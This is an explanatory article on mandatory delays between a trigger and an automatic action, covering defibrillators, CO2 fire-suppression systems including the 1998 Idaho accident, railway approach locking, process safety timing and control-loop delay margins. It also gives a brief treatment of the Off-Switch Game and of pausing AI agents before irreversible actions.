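# Mandatory delays between detection and action in automated systems

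## What a mandatory delay is and the case for it

A mandatory delay is a minimum time, set by rule or by design, that must pass between a trigger and the automatic action it calls for, even though the system could act sooner. A fire-suppression system that floods a room with gas waits while an alarm sounds before releasing the gas. A vest defibrillator delays its shock to give the patient a chance to press a button. Engineers and regulators have put similar delays into power grids, nuclear reactors, aircraft, cars, stock exchanges and spacecraft, and more recently into software agents that run on AI models.

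All of these systems run a loop. Sensors take a reading, a controller works out what the reading calls for, and some mechanism carries it out, which changes what the sensors pick up next. Latency is the time the system needs to sense, compute and act. A mandatory delay is extra time added on purpose. Engineers mostly treat latency as a nuisance. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for instance, deals with safety shields, which are programs that keep a controller from taking unsafe actions. Ordinary shields assume no lag between sensing and acting, so the work builds a worst-case lag into the calculation to identify actions that stay safe despite it.

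According to *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, the defibrillator vest needs 5 to 6 seconds to recognize a dangerous heart rhythm, which is latency. It then spends 10 seconds confirming the rhythm. This is a confirmation window, a delay during which the trigger must persist, or pass a second check, before the system acts. If the rhythm continues, the vest vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders by voice for at least 30 seconds (25 in some other groups of patients), and the patient can hold off the shock by pressing buttons. This is a veto window, a delay during which a person can cancel the action, which otherwise goes ahead.

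Longer delays tend to produce fewer spurious actions but more late ones. A spurious action is an automatic action taken on a false or misread trigger, such as a shock to a healthy heart rhythm. A late action is the right action taken too late to prevent some or all of the harm.

### Four jobs for a delay

The simplest use of a delay is to confirm a reading. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* reproduces the trace of one episode in which doctors had set a device to detect a fast heart rhythm, charge itself and then hold the shock for a minute. After 24 seconds the rhythm stopped on its own and the device aborted the shock. The original reading was correct but had gone out of date. In deciding whether to wait, an outdated reading counts as a false trigger, just as one caused by a loose electrode does.

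A delay can also let a person cancel. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes a European registry of 781 people with the vest, in which 10 received appropriate shocks and 22 prevented 47 impending shocks by pressing the buttons. Recordings later showed that the detector had been right in 24 of those 47 episodes, which were sustained ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers that the vest is meant to treat. The other episodes came from the upper chambers. Even when the detector was right, the patients were awake and could choose to wait. A registry cannot show what would have happened if they had been shocked.

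A delay can also give people time to get out of the way. Carbon dioxide puts out electrical fires at concentrations that kill, so the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires systems that flood a whole room to sound an alarm before they discharge. OSHA's *Fixed Extinguishing Systems* requires the alarm to leave employees enough time to exit safely but doesn't specify a number of seconds. For Halon 1301, another extinguishing gas, OSHA bases the permitted concentration on how quickly people can leave, with a maximum of 7 percent where they cannot get out within a minute.

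A government laboratory in Idaho had a carbon dioxide system with two such delays, 30 seconds in the alarm panel's software and 25 seconds in a mechanical device in the pipework. On July 28, 1998, thirteen workers were in the building, opening circuit breakers before maintenance, when the system released the gas without warning, killing one of them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998) could not establish the exact mechanism, but when investigators repeated the sequence, opening one breaker energized the release valves directly. The software never processed an alarm, so its 30-second delay never started. The mechanical delay apparently did run, but it gave the workers no warning because nobody had installed the pressure switches that would have sounded the alarm as gas entered the pipes.

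The remaining purpose of a delay is to stop machines from reacting to one another. When one machine's action triggers another's, both can work correctly and still drive each other to an extreme within seconds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this danger in autonomous weapons to flash crashes, the sudden collapses that trading algorithms can cause in financial markets, with automated retaliation in place of automated selling. The analogy is not evidence about weapons, but a pause anywhere in the loop gives people time to step in. Such a delay may have to be mandatory because a trader or an army that waits alone is exposed to everyone who does not.

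### What happens when the time runs out

An approval gate is a hold that ends only when a person approves the action, however long that takes. On a screen it can look just like a veto window, with a notice and a button, but a veto window lets the action through if nobody responds.

To decide what a system should do when nobody responds, a designer has to consider what silence probably means and which mistake is worse if that guess is wrong. *High Resting Heart Rates Are Associated with Early Posthospitalization Mortality* describes the vest's button press as a test of consciousness: if the patient does not respond, the device releases gel from its electrodes and delivers the shock. An approval gate would not work here, because the patients who most need the shock cannot approve it. Acting by default also suits some nuclear reactors, where a timer leads to automatic depressurization unless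 operators stop it. But if a software agent proposes to delete a company's records at three in the morning, silence most likely means that everyone is asleep, and the deletion should not go ahead just because nobody objected.

A veto window also has to be long enough to use. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) considers a weapon that selects a specific target by itself and gives its operator very little time to veto the engagement. The paper raises the question of under what conditions she can actually do so, and points out that she also needs guidance on when she should. Her ability to veto depends partly on how quickly she can react. Claims Journal (2017) reported a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car in non-critical conditions. A ten-second window would give the quickest drivers ample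 time but would close before the slowest had taken over.

Unlike a veto, which cancels a single action, an emergency stop ends the whole operation, and it does not wait for a trigger. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), drawing on a standard for industrial robots, calls for a stop function that takes priority over every other function and stays active until someone resets it by explicit confirmation. According to the guideline, a sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous, since a threat may persist while the system does nothing. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that people avoid the emergency button because of the interruption and slow restart, and let a doubtful process continue. Herrmann's alternative is a button that suspends the automation for a preset time, after which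 it resumes without anyone having to remember to restart it.

Some systems can also enter a safe mode on their own, a reduced state with few functions, when they detect a fault or cannot trust their readings. A delay holds one action for a set time, whereas safe mode changes what the whole system does until a person or a recovery routine restores it.

### The argument for enforced waiting

The case for a mandatory delay depends on four premises: some triggers are false, waiting exposes some of the false ones, a wrong action does serious or irreversible harm, and waiting prevents more harm than it causes.

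People rarely dispute that some triggers are false. The trigger at Idaho was an electrical disturbance, with no fire and no alarm signal. The possibility of a false trigger is a weaker reason for delay when the trigger is good evidence of a real problem, as when a person sees flames and pulls a handle. In the Idaho design, pulling the emergency release skipped the 30-second software delay but not the 25-second mechanical one. This is sensible because people need time to leave whether or not the fire is real.

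Whether waiting exposes errors is an empirical question, and implanted defibrillators supplied some early evidence by accident, because they need a few seconds to charge before they can deliver a shock. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that in one trial, 34 percent of the fast rhythms due for a shock ended during charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. This suggested that a longer, deliberate wait would spare patients more needless treatment. Waiting does not expose an error that lasts as long as the wait. A stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading after thirty seconds, so checking it again adds confidence without adding information. Waiting also fails when it relies on people who do not know that the delay has started.

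The harm a wrong action does depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how recoverable they are, so that software can stop and ask before the less recoverable ones. If an action is easy to undo, there is little reason to wait, because the system can reverse it if the trigger turns out to be false. But the paper cautions that even a recoverable action may do serious harm before anyone corrects it. Repeated false alarms can also lead people to turn a system off. Herrmann describes truck drivers whose braking assistant reacts when cars merge close in front of them. Some switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again, which leaves them without its protection when the hazard is real.

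The premise that waiting prevents more harm than it causes is the one most likely to fail, because it depends on how fast the hazard grows. Even a one-second delay can matter. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reported that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

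### Putting the argument into numbers

The premises combine into an inequality. Waiting pays if

(chance the trigger is false) × (cost of spurious action) × (share caught by waiting) > (chance it is real) × (added harm from lateness)

The left side is the harm that waiting prevents on an average trigger, and the right side is the harm it causes, measured in the same unit. If any factor on the left is close to zero, almost any harm from the delay makes waiting worse than acting immediately.

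A well-known model of deference to people turns out to be a special case. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Write U for the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know for certain, and π(U) for the probability that she allows it. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

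Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the robot's expectation. If she allows every action that is good for her and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot has real doubt about which kind it faces. The logic is that of free information, which can never make a rational decision worse on average. Now suppose that the action is bad with probability q, that it then costs C, and that the robot would otherwise have gone ahead. Δ comes to q × C, which is the left side of the inequality with every error caught.

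The right side is missing because the game assigns no loss to time spent waiting. The game also assumes that the person always answers, so it doesn't cover silence. It does allow for poor judgment. A person who stops good actions can push Δ below zero, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a veto window, the right side therefore needs another term for real actions that people wrongly cancel. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates another limit of the result, that a robot too unsure of what people want will defer so often that it is of little use to them.

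This example applies the inequality to a 30-second wait. All the numbers are invented, and the two hazards differ only in how much harm the wait adds.

| | Slow hazard | Fast hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the trigger is false | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of spurious action | 100 | 100 |
| Share caught by waiting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Saved by waiting, per trigger** | **10** | **10** |
| Chance the trigger is real | 0.8 | 0.8 |
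| Added harm from lateness | 2 | 50 |
| **Lost by waiting, per trigger** | **1.6** | **40** |

The delay prevents more harm than it causes when the hazard is slow. For the fast hazard, it causes four times as much harm as it prevents, and it would be worthwhile only if more than half of all triggers were false. At a false-trigger rate of 0.2, the delay breaks even at an added harm of 12.5.

The designer of a real system can also change the length of the wait, which affects both the benefits and the risks of waiting. The defibrillator vest has separate settings for this reason. Among the patients in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, the response time was typically 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia, which some people tolerate long enough to press a button, and 25 seconds for ventricular fibrillation, which generally stops the circulation.

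## How a delay is specified and enforced

The specification of a delay has to cover more than the length of the wait. Two timers set to 30 seconds can behave very differently if one starts again from zero whenever the alarm signal drops out and the other keeps counting, or if a power failure stops only one of them. Engineers often write the specification as a state machine, which lists the conditions a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

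A basic delay timer is idle, counting or expired. The designer must choose what starts the count. In the Idaho building where carbon dioxide killed a worker in 1998, any one of 14 heat detectors could start it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. A designer more concerned about false alarms can require two detectors, so that the first sounds a local alarm and only the second starts the countdown.

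The designer also decides whether the timer latches. A latched timer keeps counting after its triggering signal clears. An unlatched timer goes idle when the signal clears and restarts from zero if the signal returns.

Systems differ in whether people can intervene. Nobody could abort the Idaho discharge once it had begun. Some fire codes allow an abort button that restarts the timer, postponing the gas for one more cycle unless someone presses it again. The button doesn't cancel the release, so the system still works if the person who pressed it collapses. Operators at some nuclear reactors can also restart the timer that leads to depressurization.

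When the time runs out, some timers carry out an action and others only permit one. A fire suppression system releases its gas. A railway timer unlocks the points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, but they don't move until someone sets a new route. This difference determines which failures are safe. If a railway timer sticks, the points stay locked and trains run late. If a fire timer sticks, the fire keeps burning, and if it finishes early, the gas reaches people who are still inside. Neither failure is safe, which is one reason these systems also have a lever for releasing the gas by hand.

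### The same 30 seconds with a flickering signal

Suppose a detector has a loose wire, or the smoke around it is hovering near the alarm threshold. The table shows how long after the first signal each of two 30-second timers would act.

| Signal from the detector | Unlatched timer | Latched timer |
|---|---|---|
| On continuously | 30 s | 30 s |
| On for 1 s, then off for good | never | 30 s |
| On for 20 s, off for 1 s, repeating | never | 30 s |

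The unlatched timer correctly does not act on the one-second blip, but it also does not act on a signal that is on 95 percent of the time, which could easily come from a real fire. The latched timer acts in both cases. A third kind of timer adds up the seconds during which the signal is on. It would act on the flickering signal after 31 seconds but not on a single blip. However, unless something clears the total, thirty blips spread over a month would set it off.

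Whether the timer should reset or latch when the signal clears depends on the purpose of the delay. A confirmation window checks whether the signal persists, so its timer should reset, perhaps with an allowance for dropouts of a second or two. An evacuation delay should latch, so that it continues even if the signal clears. Otherwise the alarm would stop and start while people were leaving, and some of them might take the silence for an all-clear. A system that needs both can use a short unlatched timer followed by a latched one.

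### Where the timer sits

A delay can be set by a few lines of code in the controller whose action it delays, by a separate safety controller with its own processor and power supply, or by a physical part that the signal has to pass through, like the coil of optical fibre that slows orders to the IEX stock exchange. Code in the same controller is the cheapest option and the easiest to change, but a fault in that controller can also disable the delay.

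This happened at Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, whose *Identification of the Specific Mechanism by which the CO2 System* (1999) established the mechanism that the accident board had left open. When workers cut the mains supply to the fire panel, the voltage at its microprocessor fell below the working range before the standby battery took over. The chip then produced stray pulses, some of which looked like commands to release the gas. The next circuits accepted them, and the release circuits still had enough power to open the valves. The pulses bypassed the panel's program, which controlled the countdown and the alarm.

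The mechanical delay in the pipework, a device like a small pressure tank with a narrow opening, needed no electricity. The U.S. Department of Energy board traced the gas release to a circuit breaker that workers had opened earlier in the sequence, although the gas seemed to arrive when they opened the last of the eight. The board attributed the lag to this device. The mechanical delay therefore apparently worked despite a fault that defeated the software delay.

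For a delay to be independent, every path from the trigger to the action has to run through it. Even a separate safety controller gives no protection if a stray current can reach the valve without passing through the controller. The warning has to be independent too. The board estimated that a pressure switch upstream of the mechanical delay would have given the workers 25 to 55 seconds of warning. Designers had included such switches in the 1971 drawings but then deleted them, and the contractor left them out again when it replaced the panel in 1997.

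### Carbon dioxide: warn, wait, then flood

Carbon dioxide systems need a reliable delay because people have so little time to escape once the gas reaches them. According to *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, flooding a room takes a concentration of at least 34 percent. Above 17 percent, people lose purposeful control of their movements, fall unconscious and die within a minute of first breathing the gas.

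The main US standard for these systems is NFPA 12, the National Fire Protection Association's *Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* (latest edition 2025). According to AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Guidance for Carbon Dioxide Time Delays* (2020), the standard has required a pneumatic timer and a pneumatic alarm on every system that could endanger people since its 2005 edition. Until then, control panels had usually handled both the delay and the alarm, and neither operated in several incidents where gas escaped without the panel's involvement. The pressure of the escaping gas drives the pneumatic timer and siren. Electronic timers may supplement the pneumatic ones but cannot replace them. Owners had to convert older systems by December 31, 2008.

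The 2008 wording of NFPA 12, reproduced in ORR Protection's *NFPA Standard #12 Upgrade* (2019), requires a delay long enough for people to get out from the spots farthest from the exits, but does not fix a number of seconds. Owners must establish the time needed through dry runs, which must include the time people take to recognize the alarm. The timer the bulletin describes is factory-set to 22 seconds and can be adjusted from 5 to 90 seconds.

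US rules for gas fire-extinguishing systems on ships set a minimum delay of 20 seconds. The delay must also be long enough for one person to walk from the farthest part of the space to the main exit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pre-discharge alarms and time delay devices* allows the timer an error of −0/+20 percent, so a 30-second timer may run for 30 to 36 seconds. The timer can't run short because that can trap someone in the space, which is worse than giving the fire a few more seconds.

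A fire keeps growing during the delay. Fire engineers commonly model a fire's early power as proportional to the square of the time since ignition. On that model, a fire detected after 30 seconds is four times as powerful after another 30. After the full 55 seconds of the two Idaho delays, it would be about eight times as powerful. NFPA 12 therefore lets designers omit the delay where waiting would create an unacceptable risk to people or unacceptable damage to critical equipment, provided that someone locks the system out whenever people are in the space. NFPA (2024) similarly revised its standard for less toxic extinguishing gases, giving aerosol filling rooms and automated paint booths as examples of places where fire may grow too fast for a delay.

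Some industries use the gas often and need it quickly. According to EPA, a typical aluminium rolling mill has about one fire a week, and the gas starts to flow in under five seconds. These systems spray the machine without flooding the room, so workers only need to step back.

The record of deaths is incomplete. A 1998 draft of the EPA report, quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy board, counted 63 deaths and 89 injuries from accidental and other discharges since 1975. Lim's *Seoul City Warns of Carbon Dioxide Fire Extinguishing System Gas Leak Accidents* reported six accidents in Seoul from 2018 to March 2022, with four deaths and 25 injuries. Four of the six resulted from negligence, such as mistakes during inspections. These totals do not show how many people a working delay would have saved, and they do not include fires that spread during a delay.

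### Bypasses and lockouts

A bypass can shorten a delay when someone knows that the full wait is unnecessary. Ansul's *Pneumatic Time Delay*, a manufacturer's data sheet, describes a timer with a manual release that overrides the delay instantly. ORR Protection's *CO2 Fire Prevention Safety* explains that the bypass is for a person who has seen the fire, knows that the room is empty and does not want to wait 30 seconds for the timing bottle to fill. A bypass is dangerous if someone leaves it open. NFPA 12 requires electrical monitoring of any bypass that can stay open, so that the panel shows when it is open.

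The Ansul timer also takes a while to reset. After a discharge, its pressure falls slowly, and its valve closes again only once the pressure has dropped. A second release before the valve closes would presumably pass through with little or no delay.

Maintenance needs the opposite kind of bypass, one that prevents the action altogether. At the briefing before the Idaho accident, an operator asked whether the crew should remove the electric control heads from the gas cylinders, and was told that disabling the system at the fire panel would prevent any discharge. The crew disabled it in software at 5:44 p.m., and the gas discharged at 6:11. Their protection depended on the same panel that failed. The laboratory's written procedure had called for a physical lockout since 1982, but nobody followed it for this job.

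The 2008 edition of NFPA 12 forbids using an electrical disconnect switch in place of a lockout valve, which physically blocks the gas. If the owner wants fire protection to continue during a lockout, a person with portable extinguishing equipment has to stand watch. According to the City of Yokohama's *Technical standards for carbon dioxide fire extinguishing equipment have changed* (2022), Japan adopted a similar approach after a series of fatal accidents, in rules that took effect in April 2023. The city tells building owners that they must close the valve and switch the system to manual whenever someone enters the protected space. While the valve is closed, a worker's safety doesn't depend on hearing an alarm and getting out in time.

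### Holding the points for an approaching train

A signaller may give a train a green signal and then return it to red when the train is already too close to stop. If the points moved at once, the train could derail on them or run into the path of another train. Railways prevent this with approach locking, which delays any change to the route. *Locking, approach*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines the lock as taking effect while a train is within a specified distance of a signal that allows it to proceed. After the signal returns to its most restrictive setting, a predetermined time must pass before the points can move or a conflicting route can get a proceed signal. Time locking is simpler and imposes the wait whether or not a train is near. *Approach or time locking*, in the same code, requires one or the other wherever a signal can show anything more favourable than "proceed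 at restricted speed".

The length of the wait comes from how trains move. Dutton, in *Approach Distances And Times*, set out the American method in 1950. The engineer takes a point 1,500 feet before the approach signal, the one that warns drivers about the signal ahead, and calculates how long a train would need to cover the distance from there at 30 miles an hour. If the approach signal stands 5,000 feet before the signal that protects the points (an invented but plausible figure), the train has 6,500 feet to cover at 44 feet per second:

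6,500 ÷ 44 ≈ 148 seconds

The wait is longer if it is calculated for a slow train. A fast train that cannot stop will have passed the signal well before the timer expires, and track sensors then keep the points locked while the train is over them. A train moving at less than 30 miles an hour might still be approaching the signal when the timer expires, but it can stop in a much shorter distance.

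British times are of the same order. In *Approach locking*, a discussion on a signalling simulator forum, Steamer and Fulcher (2015) mention 120, 180 and 240 seconds in different areas and explain that designers calculate the time for each signal. Slow movements need less time. *Signal Time Out* (2023), from the same forum, describes a 30-second release for a shunting signal. Rules printed alongside Carpenter's *Adjustment of Clock-Work Time Releases*, a Philadelphia signal engineer's guide to setting clockwork timers, give a minimum of 20 seconds for slow-speed signals.

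A four-minute delay blocks a busy junction for a long time. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1979), a British standard catalogued by the rail industry's safety body, tied release times to the spacing of signals. Its replacement, RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1988), reduced them for major stations and critical junctions. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1991) added an indication to show signallers when the time had expired, which suggests that the delay had caused them some uncertainty.

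Another way to reduce the drawbacks of a delay is to end it once it is no longer needed. Transport for NSW's *Quick Release of Approach Locking* describes releasing the lock once sensors detect that the train has passed the signal. A flickering sensor would be dangerous because it could look like a passing train and free the points too early. To prevent this, one of the signals in *Signal Time Out* requires a sequence that a single faulty sensor cannot produce. The first section of track beyond the signal has to become occupied and then clear, and the next section has to be occupied as well.

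Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* prohibit returning a signal to stop in front of an approaching train until the locomotive engineer has confirmed that the train can stop short of it. This requirement does not apply in an emergency, when there may be no time to ask the engineer, and a timed lock matters most in those cases.

### Testing and formal checking

A timer that operates only a few times in its life can be faulty for years without anyone noticing, so it needs testing. The basic test for a railway lock is to clear a signal, cancel it, and measure how long the points stay locked. The American Public Transportation Association's *Time Locking Tests* (2022) provides procedures for US transit systems. In Idaho, the contractor had changed the panel's program without repeating the acceptance tests. The U.S. Department of Energy board noted that such tests cover more than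 the change itself and would have given engineers further chances to notice the missing pressure switches.

They might still have missed the fault in the panel. Investigators of the accident at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory cut the power to panels of the same model more than 1,000 times, and the gas release fired just over 30 times. If the true rate were 3 percent, a single test would have a 97 percent chance of missing the fault, and a 90 percent chance of seeing it would require about 76 tests. The rate evidently varied, though. It rose with temperature, and the panel from the accident fired at the first attempt when investigators repeated the sequence. Two well-known testing organizations, Factory Mutual and Underwriters Laboratories, had approved the model. The built-in battery charger largely hid the defect, but the laboratory used an external charger because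 a local standard called for 60 hours of backup power, which required larger batteries.

Formal checking can cover cases that tests are likely to miss. Engineers describe the system as a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks. For a 30-second delay after a fire alarm, the clock *x* starts at zero when the alarm sounds. The automaton may move from "counting" to "released" only when *x* ≥ 30, and it must do so by *x* = 36 if the timer has the tolerance allowed by the ship rules. A program called a model checker then examines every possible order and timing of events. It can cover infinitely many possibilities by grouping them into a finite number of cases that behave alike.

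The engineer gives the checker properties that must always hold. These might be that no gas enters the room until the alarm has sounded for 30 seconds, and that gas enters within 36 seconds of the first signal unless someone cancels. The unlatched timer fails the second property, and the checker would produce a counterexample, such as a signal that repeatedly drops out after 29 seconds.

Such a proof covers only the events in the model. The accident board reviewed the Idaho panel's program and found no obvious errors, so a model of the program alone might well have passed. To expose the fault, the engineer would have had to model a power loss after which the chip could send a release command from any state. In that model, the software delay fails the first property. Adding the pipe delay holds the gas back, but the room still has no alarm. With a pressure switch as well, the design can guarantee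 a warning for as long as the pipe delay lasts, even when the panel fails.

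## How long a system can afford to wait

A delay that works as specified can still be too long. The inequality for deciding whether to wait includes the added harm from acting late. Engineers often start with a simpler figure, the time left before any harm occurs.

Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. The term comes from international standards for automatic protection in chemical plants, refineries and similar facilities. *Configuring the safety program*, part of a Siemens manual, describes it as how long a process can be left alone without becoming dangerous.

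The counterpart in cars is the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The minimum matters because the same fault can be more urgent in one situation than in another. A steering fault might take several seconds to cause a crash on a wide, empty road but less than one second beside oncoming traffic, and the design has to suit the shorter time. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs but currently judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins, so a limit stated in milliseconds may be less exact than it looks.

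### When the clock starts

Much of the process safety time can pass before a safety system has anything to detect. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the committee for IEC 61511, the main safety standard for process plants, gave an example in a 2025 podcast. A pump that supplies coolant to a chemical reactor fails, which starts the process safety time. The coolant keeps moving for a while, then heat builds up and the temperature climbs through its normal range. The metal sleeve around the temperature sensor also has to warm up. The safety system cannot begin to inject a chemical that stops the reaction until the reading crosses the trip point, perhaps minutes later.

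Suppose the vessel would burst ten minutes after the pump failed, and the reading took eight minutes to cross the trip point. A five-minute delay would then end three minutes after the explosion, even though it is shorter than the ten-minute process safety time.

IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify how quickly each safety function must respond to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. Marszal says the committee intends to replace "process safety time" in this requirement with "maximum equipment response time", which starts at the trip point. The set of standards IEC (2026) was selling in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. Some engineers already measure from the trip point and call the result process safety time, so a designer who receives a figure has to check which event it was measured from.

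### The time budget

Everything that happens after the trip point has to fit into the time that remains:

sensing + logic + added delay + actuator travel + margin ≤ time from trip point to harm

The actuator, which carries out the action, is often the slowest part. Kenexis normally allows one second for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. Valves close at roughly an inch per second, so a 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds. Marszal contrasts this with a compressor that is spinning too fast, where the whole response has to take a second or two, or even less. A confirmation window of several seconds would be too long in that case.

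Engineers disagree about how much margin to leave. A common rule of thumb is that the whole response should take less than half the available time. Marszal rejects the rule and says the response only has to be faster than the limit. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, treats the margin as room for equipment to slow down with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. Over ten years, the 50 percent rule allows equipment to slow by about 7 percent a year, compounded. Dearden suggests allowing 0.5 percent a year for electronics, 2 percent for sensors and valves in clean service, and 7 percent as a starting point where deposits are likely. Dearden offers these figures "for want of anything better" and tells users to replace them with their own experience.

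The delay a designer can add depends heavily on the choice of margin. Suppose harm follows 30 seconds after the trip point and the equipment takes 10 seconds when new, divided as Kenexis divides it. After ten years, the equipment would take about 12 seconds in clean service, leaving 18 for a delay, or about 19 seconds with deposits, leaving 11. The 50 percent rule would leave 5. The designer also has to allow for the longest time the timer might run. With the +20 percent tolerance that US rules allow on ships, an 11-second allowance means setting the timer to 9 seconds.

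A designer who needs more time can lower the trip point so that the system reacts earlier. Ordinary fluctuations will then cross it more often, which means more false triggers to check.

ISO 26262 calls for a similar budget, in which the time to detect a fault plus the time to react to it must fit within the fault tolerant time interval. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard requires engineers to divide up this interval but gives very little guidance on how. Detection can take up more of it than expected. According to a Texas Instruments chip safety manual, some checks run continuously and others only periodically. If a check runs every 50 milliseconds, a fault that occurs just after one check goes undetected until the next, 50 milliseconds later. Requiring three failed checks in a row, a simple confirmation window, raises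 the worst case to 150 milliseconds.

### Turning seconds into distance

When a person or a hazard is moving, a delay uses up distance equal to the speed multiplied by the length of the delay. A car travels this distance before its brakes come on, and a descending aircraft loses height in the same way before an automatic pull-up.

Factory engineers use it to place light curtains, rows of light beams in front of a dangerous machine that stop it when someone breaks a beam. The 2010 edition of the standard for this, ISO 13855, used the formula

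S = K × T + C

where S is the distance from the curtain to the danger, K is the speed of the approaching person, T is the time from breaking the beam to making the machine safe, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the beams detect it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the current, third edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives its formula as

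S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> is the new reaching distance, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and worn brakes. K is the approach speed. It is 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms, so each extra 0.1 second of delay adds 200 millimetres to the required distance. For walking it is 1,600 millimetres per second, which adds 160 millimetres.

If a machine takes 0.4 seconds to stop, the K × T part of the safety distance (approach speed times total stopping time) is 640 millimetres at walking speed. A one-second confirmation window would increase it to 2,240 millimetres. The extra distance takes up floor space and could leave enough room for a person to stand between the light curtain and the machine, where the curtain might no longer detect them. ISO requires additional protection against an unexpected restart in such cases.

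The required distance from the machine depends on added allowances as well as timing. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* reports that the allowance for uncovered two-hand controls, which keep both of an operator's hands on buttons, rose from 250 to 550 millimetres. This increase adds as much distance as an extra 0.15 seconds of delay would at the hand speed of 2,000 millimetres per second. The formula doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall toward the machine.

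The current edition adds the machine's own travel when the hazard moves. If a mobile robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second toward someone walking toward it, each extra 0.1 second before it brakes brings them 310 millimetres closer.

### Delays inside a feedback loop

Stopping a press or closing a valve is a single protective action, and it still works after a delay if it happens before the harm. A feedback loop, such as an autopilot, measures and corrects continuously, so a delay means that every correction is based on an old measurement. If an aircraft has drifted right, a late correction to the left may arrive when the aircraft is already back on course and push it too far left. The next correction is late too, and the swings can grow.

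Engineers analyse this by treating a disturbance as a mixture of waves. A delay shifts each wave by an angle called the phase lag:

phase lag = frequency × delay

The frequency is in radians per second and the lag is in radians, where a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees. A half-second delay barely shifts a wave with a one-hour period, but it shifts a wave with a one-second period by half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose the disturbance reinforces it.

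The damage depends on how strongly the loop responds. In a typical loop, the response to slow waves is larger than the wave itself and the response to fast ones is smaller. The two are equal at the crossover frequency. The phase margin is the additional lag that the loop can take at this frequency before it becomes unstable. *Delay and delay margin*, a chapter of a control textbook, derives the longest delay an engineer can add:

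delay margin = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency

O'Reilly's textbook *Process Control* recommends a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, or about 1.05 radians. At 60 degrees and a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second, the delay margin, which is the added delay that brings the loop to the edge of instability, is 1.05 ÷ 2, or about 0.52 seconds. A delay margin of 30 seconds with the same phase margin would require a crossover frequency of 0.035 radians per second, at which one cycle takes about three minutes. Such a loop could do little about disturbances that last only seconds.

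Stronger correction usually reduces the delay a loop can tolerate. In an example from *Delay and delay margin*, making the response ten times as strong cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to about 0.3. Some loops, such as those controlling structures that vibrate in several modes, have more than one crossover frequency. *Adaptive Control* (2024) says to calculate the delay margin at each one and take the smallest. If the loop in the example also had a phase margin of 90 degrees at 20 radians per second, its delay margin would be only 0.08 seconds, even though 90 degrees sounds safer than 60.

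### Processes that run away

Some processes move further from where they should be unless something keeps correcting them. For these there is a limit that no adjustment of the correction's strength can overcome. Let y be the deviation, a the rate at which it grows by itself, k the strength of the correction and τ the delay:

rate of change of y = a × y(now) − k × y(τ seconds ago)

This is proportional feedback, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the measured deviation. Without a delay, it works whenever k is greater than a. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the delay at which it stops working:

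τ* = arccos(a/k) ÷ √(k² − a²)

The table shows the results of this formula for three strengths of correction. The last column is for a deviation that doubles every 10 seconds if uncorrected.

| Strength of correction | Delay must be shorter than | With doubling every 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × a | 0.94 ÷ a | 13.5 s |
| 2 × a | 0.60 ÷ a | 8.7 s |
| 5 × a | 0.28 ÷ a | 4.0 s |

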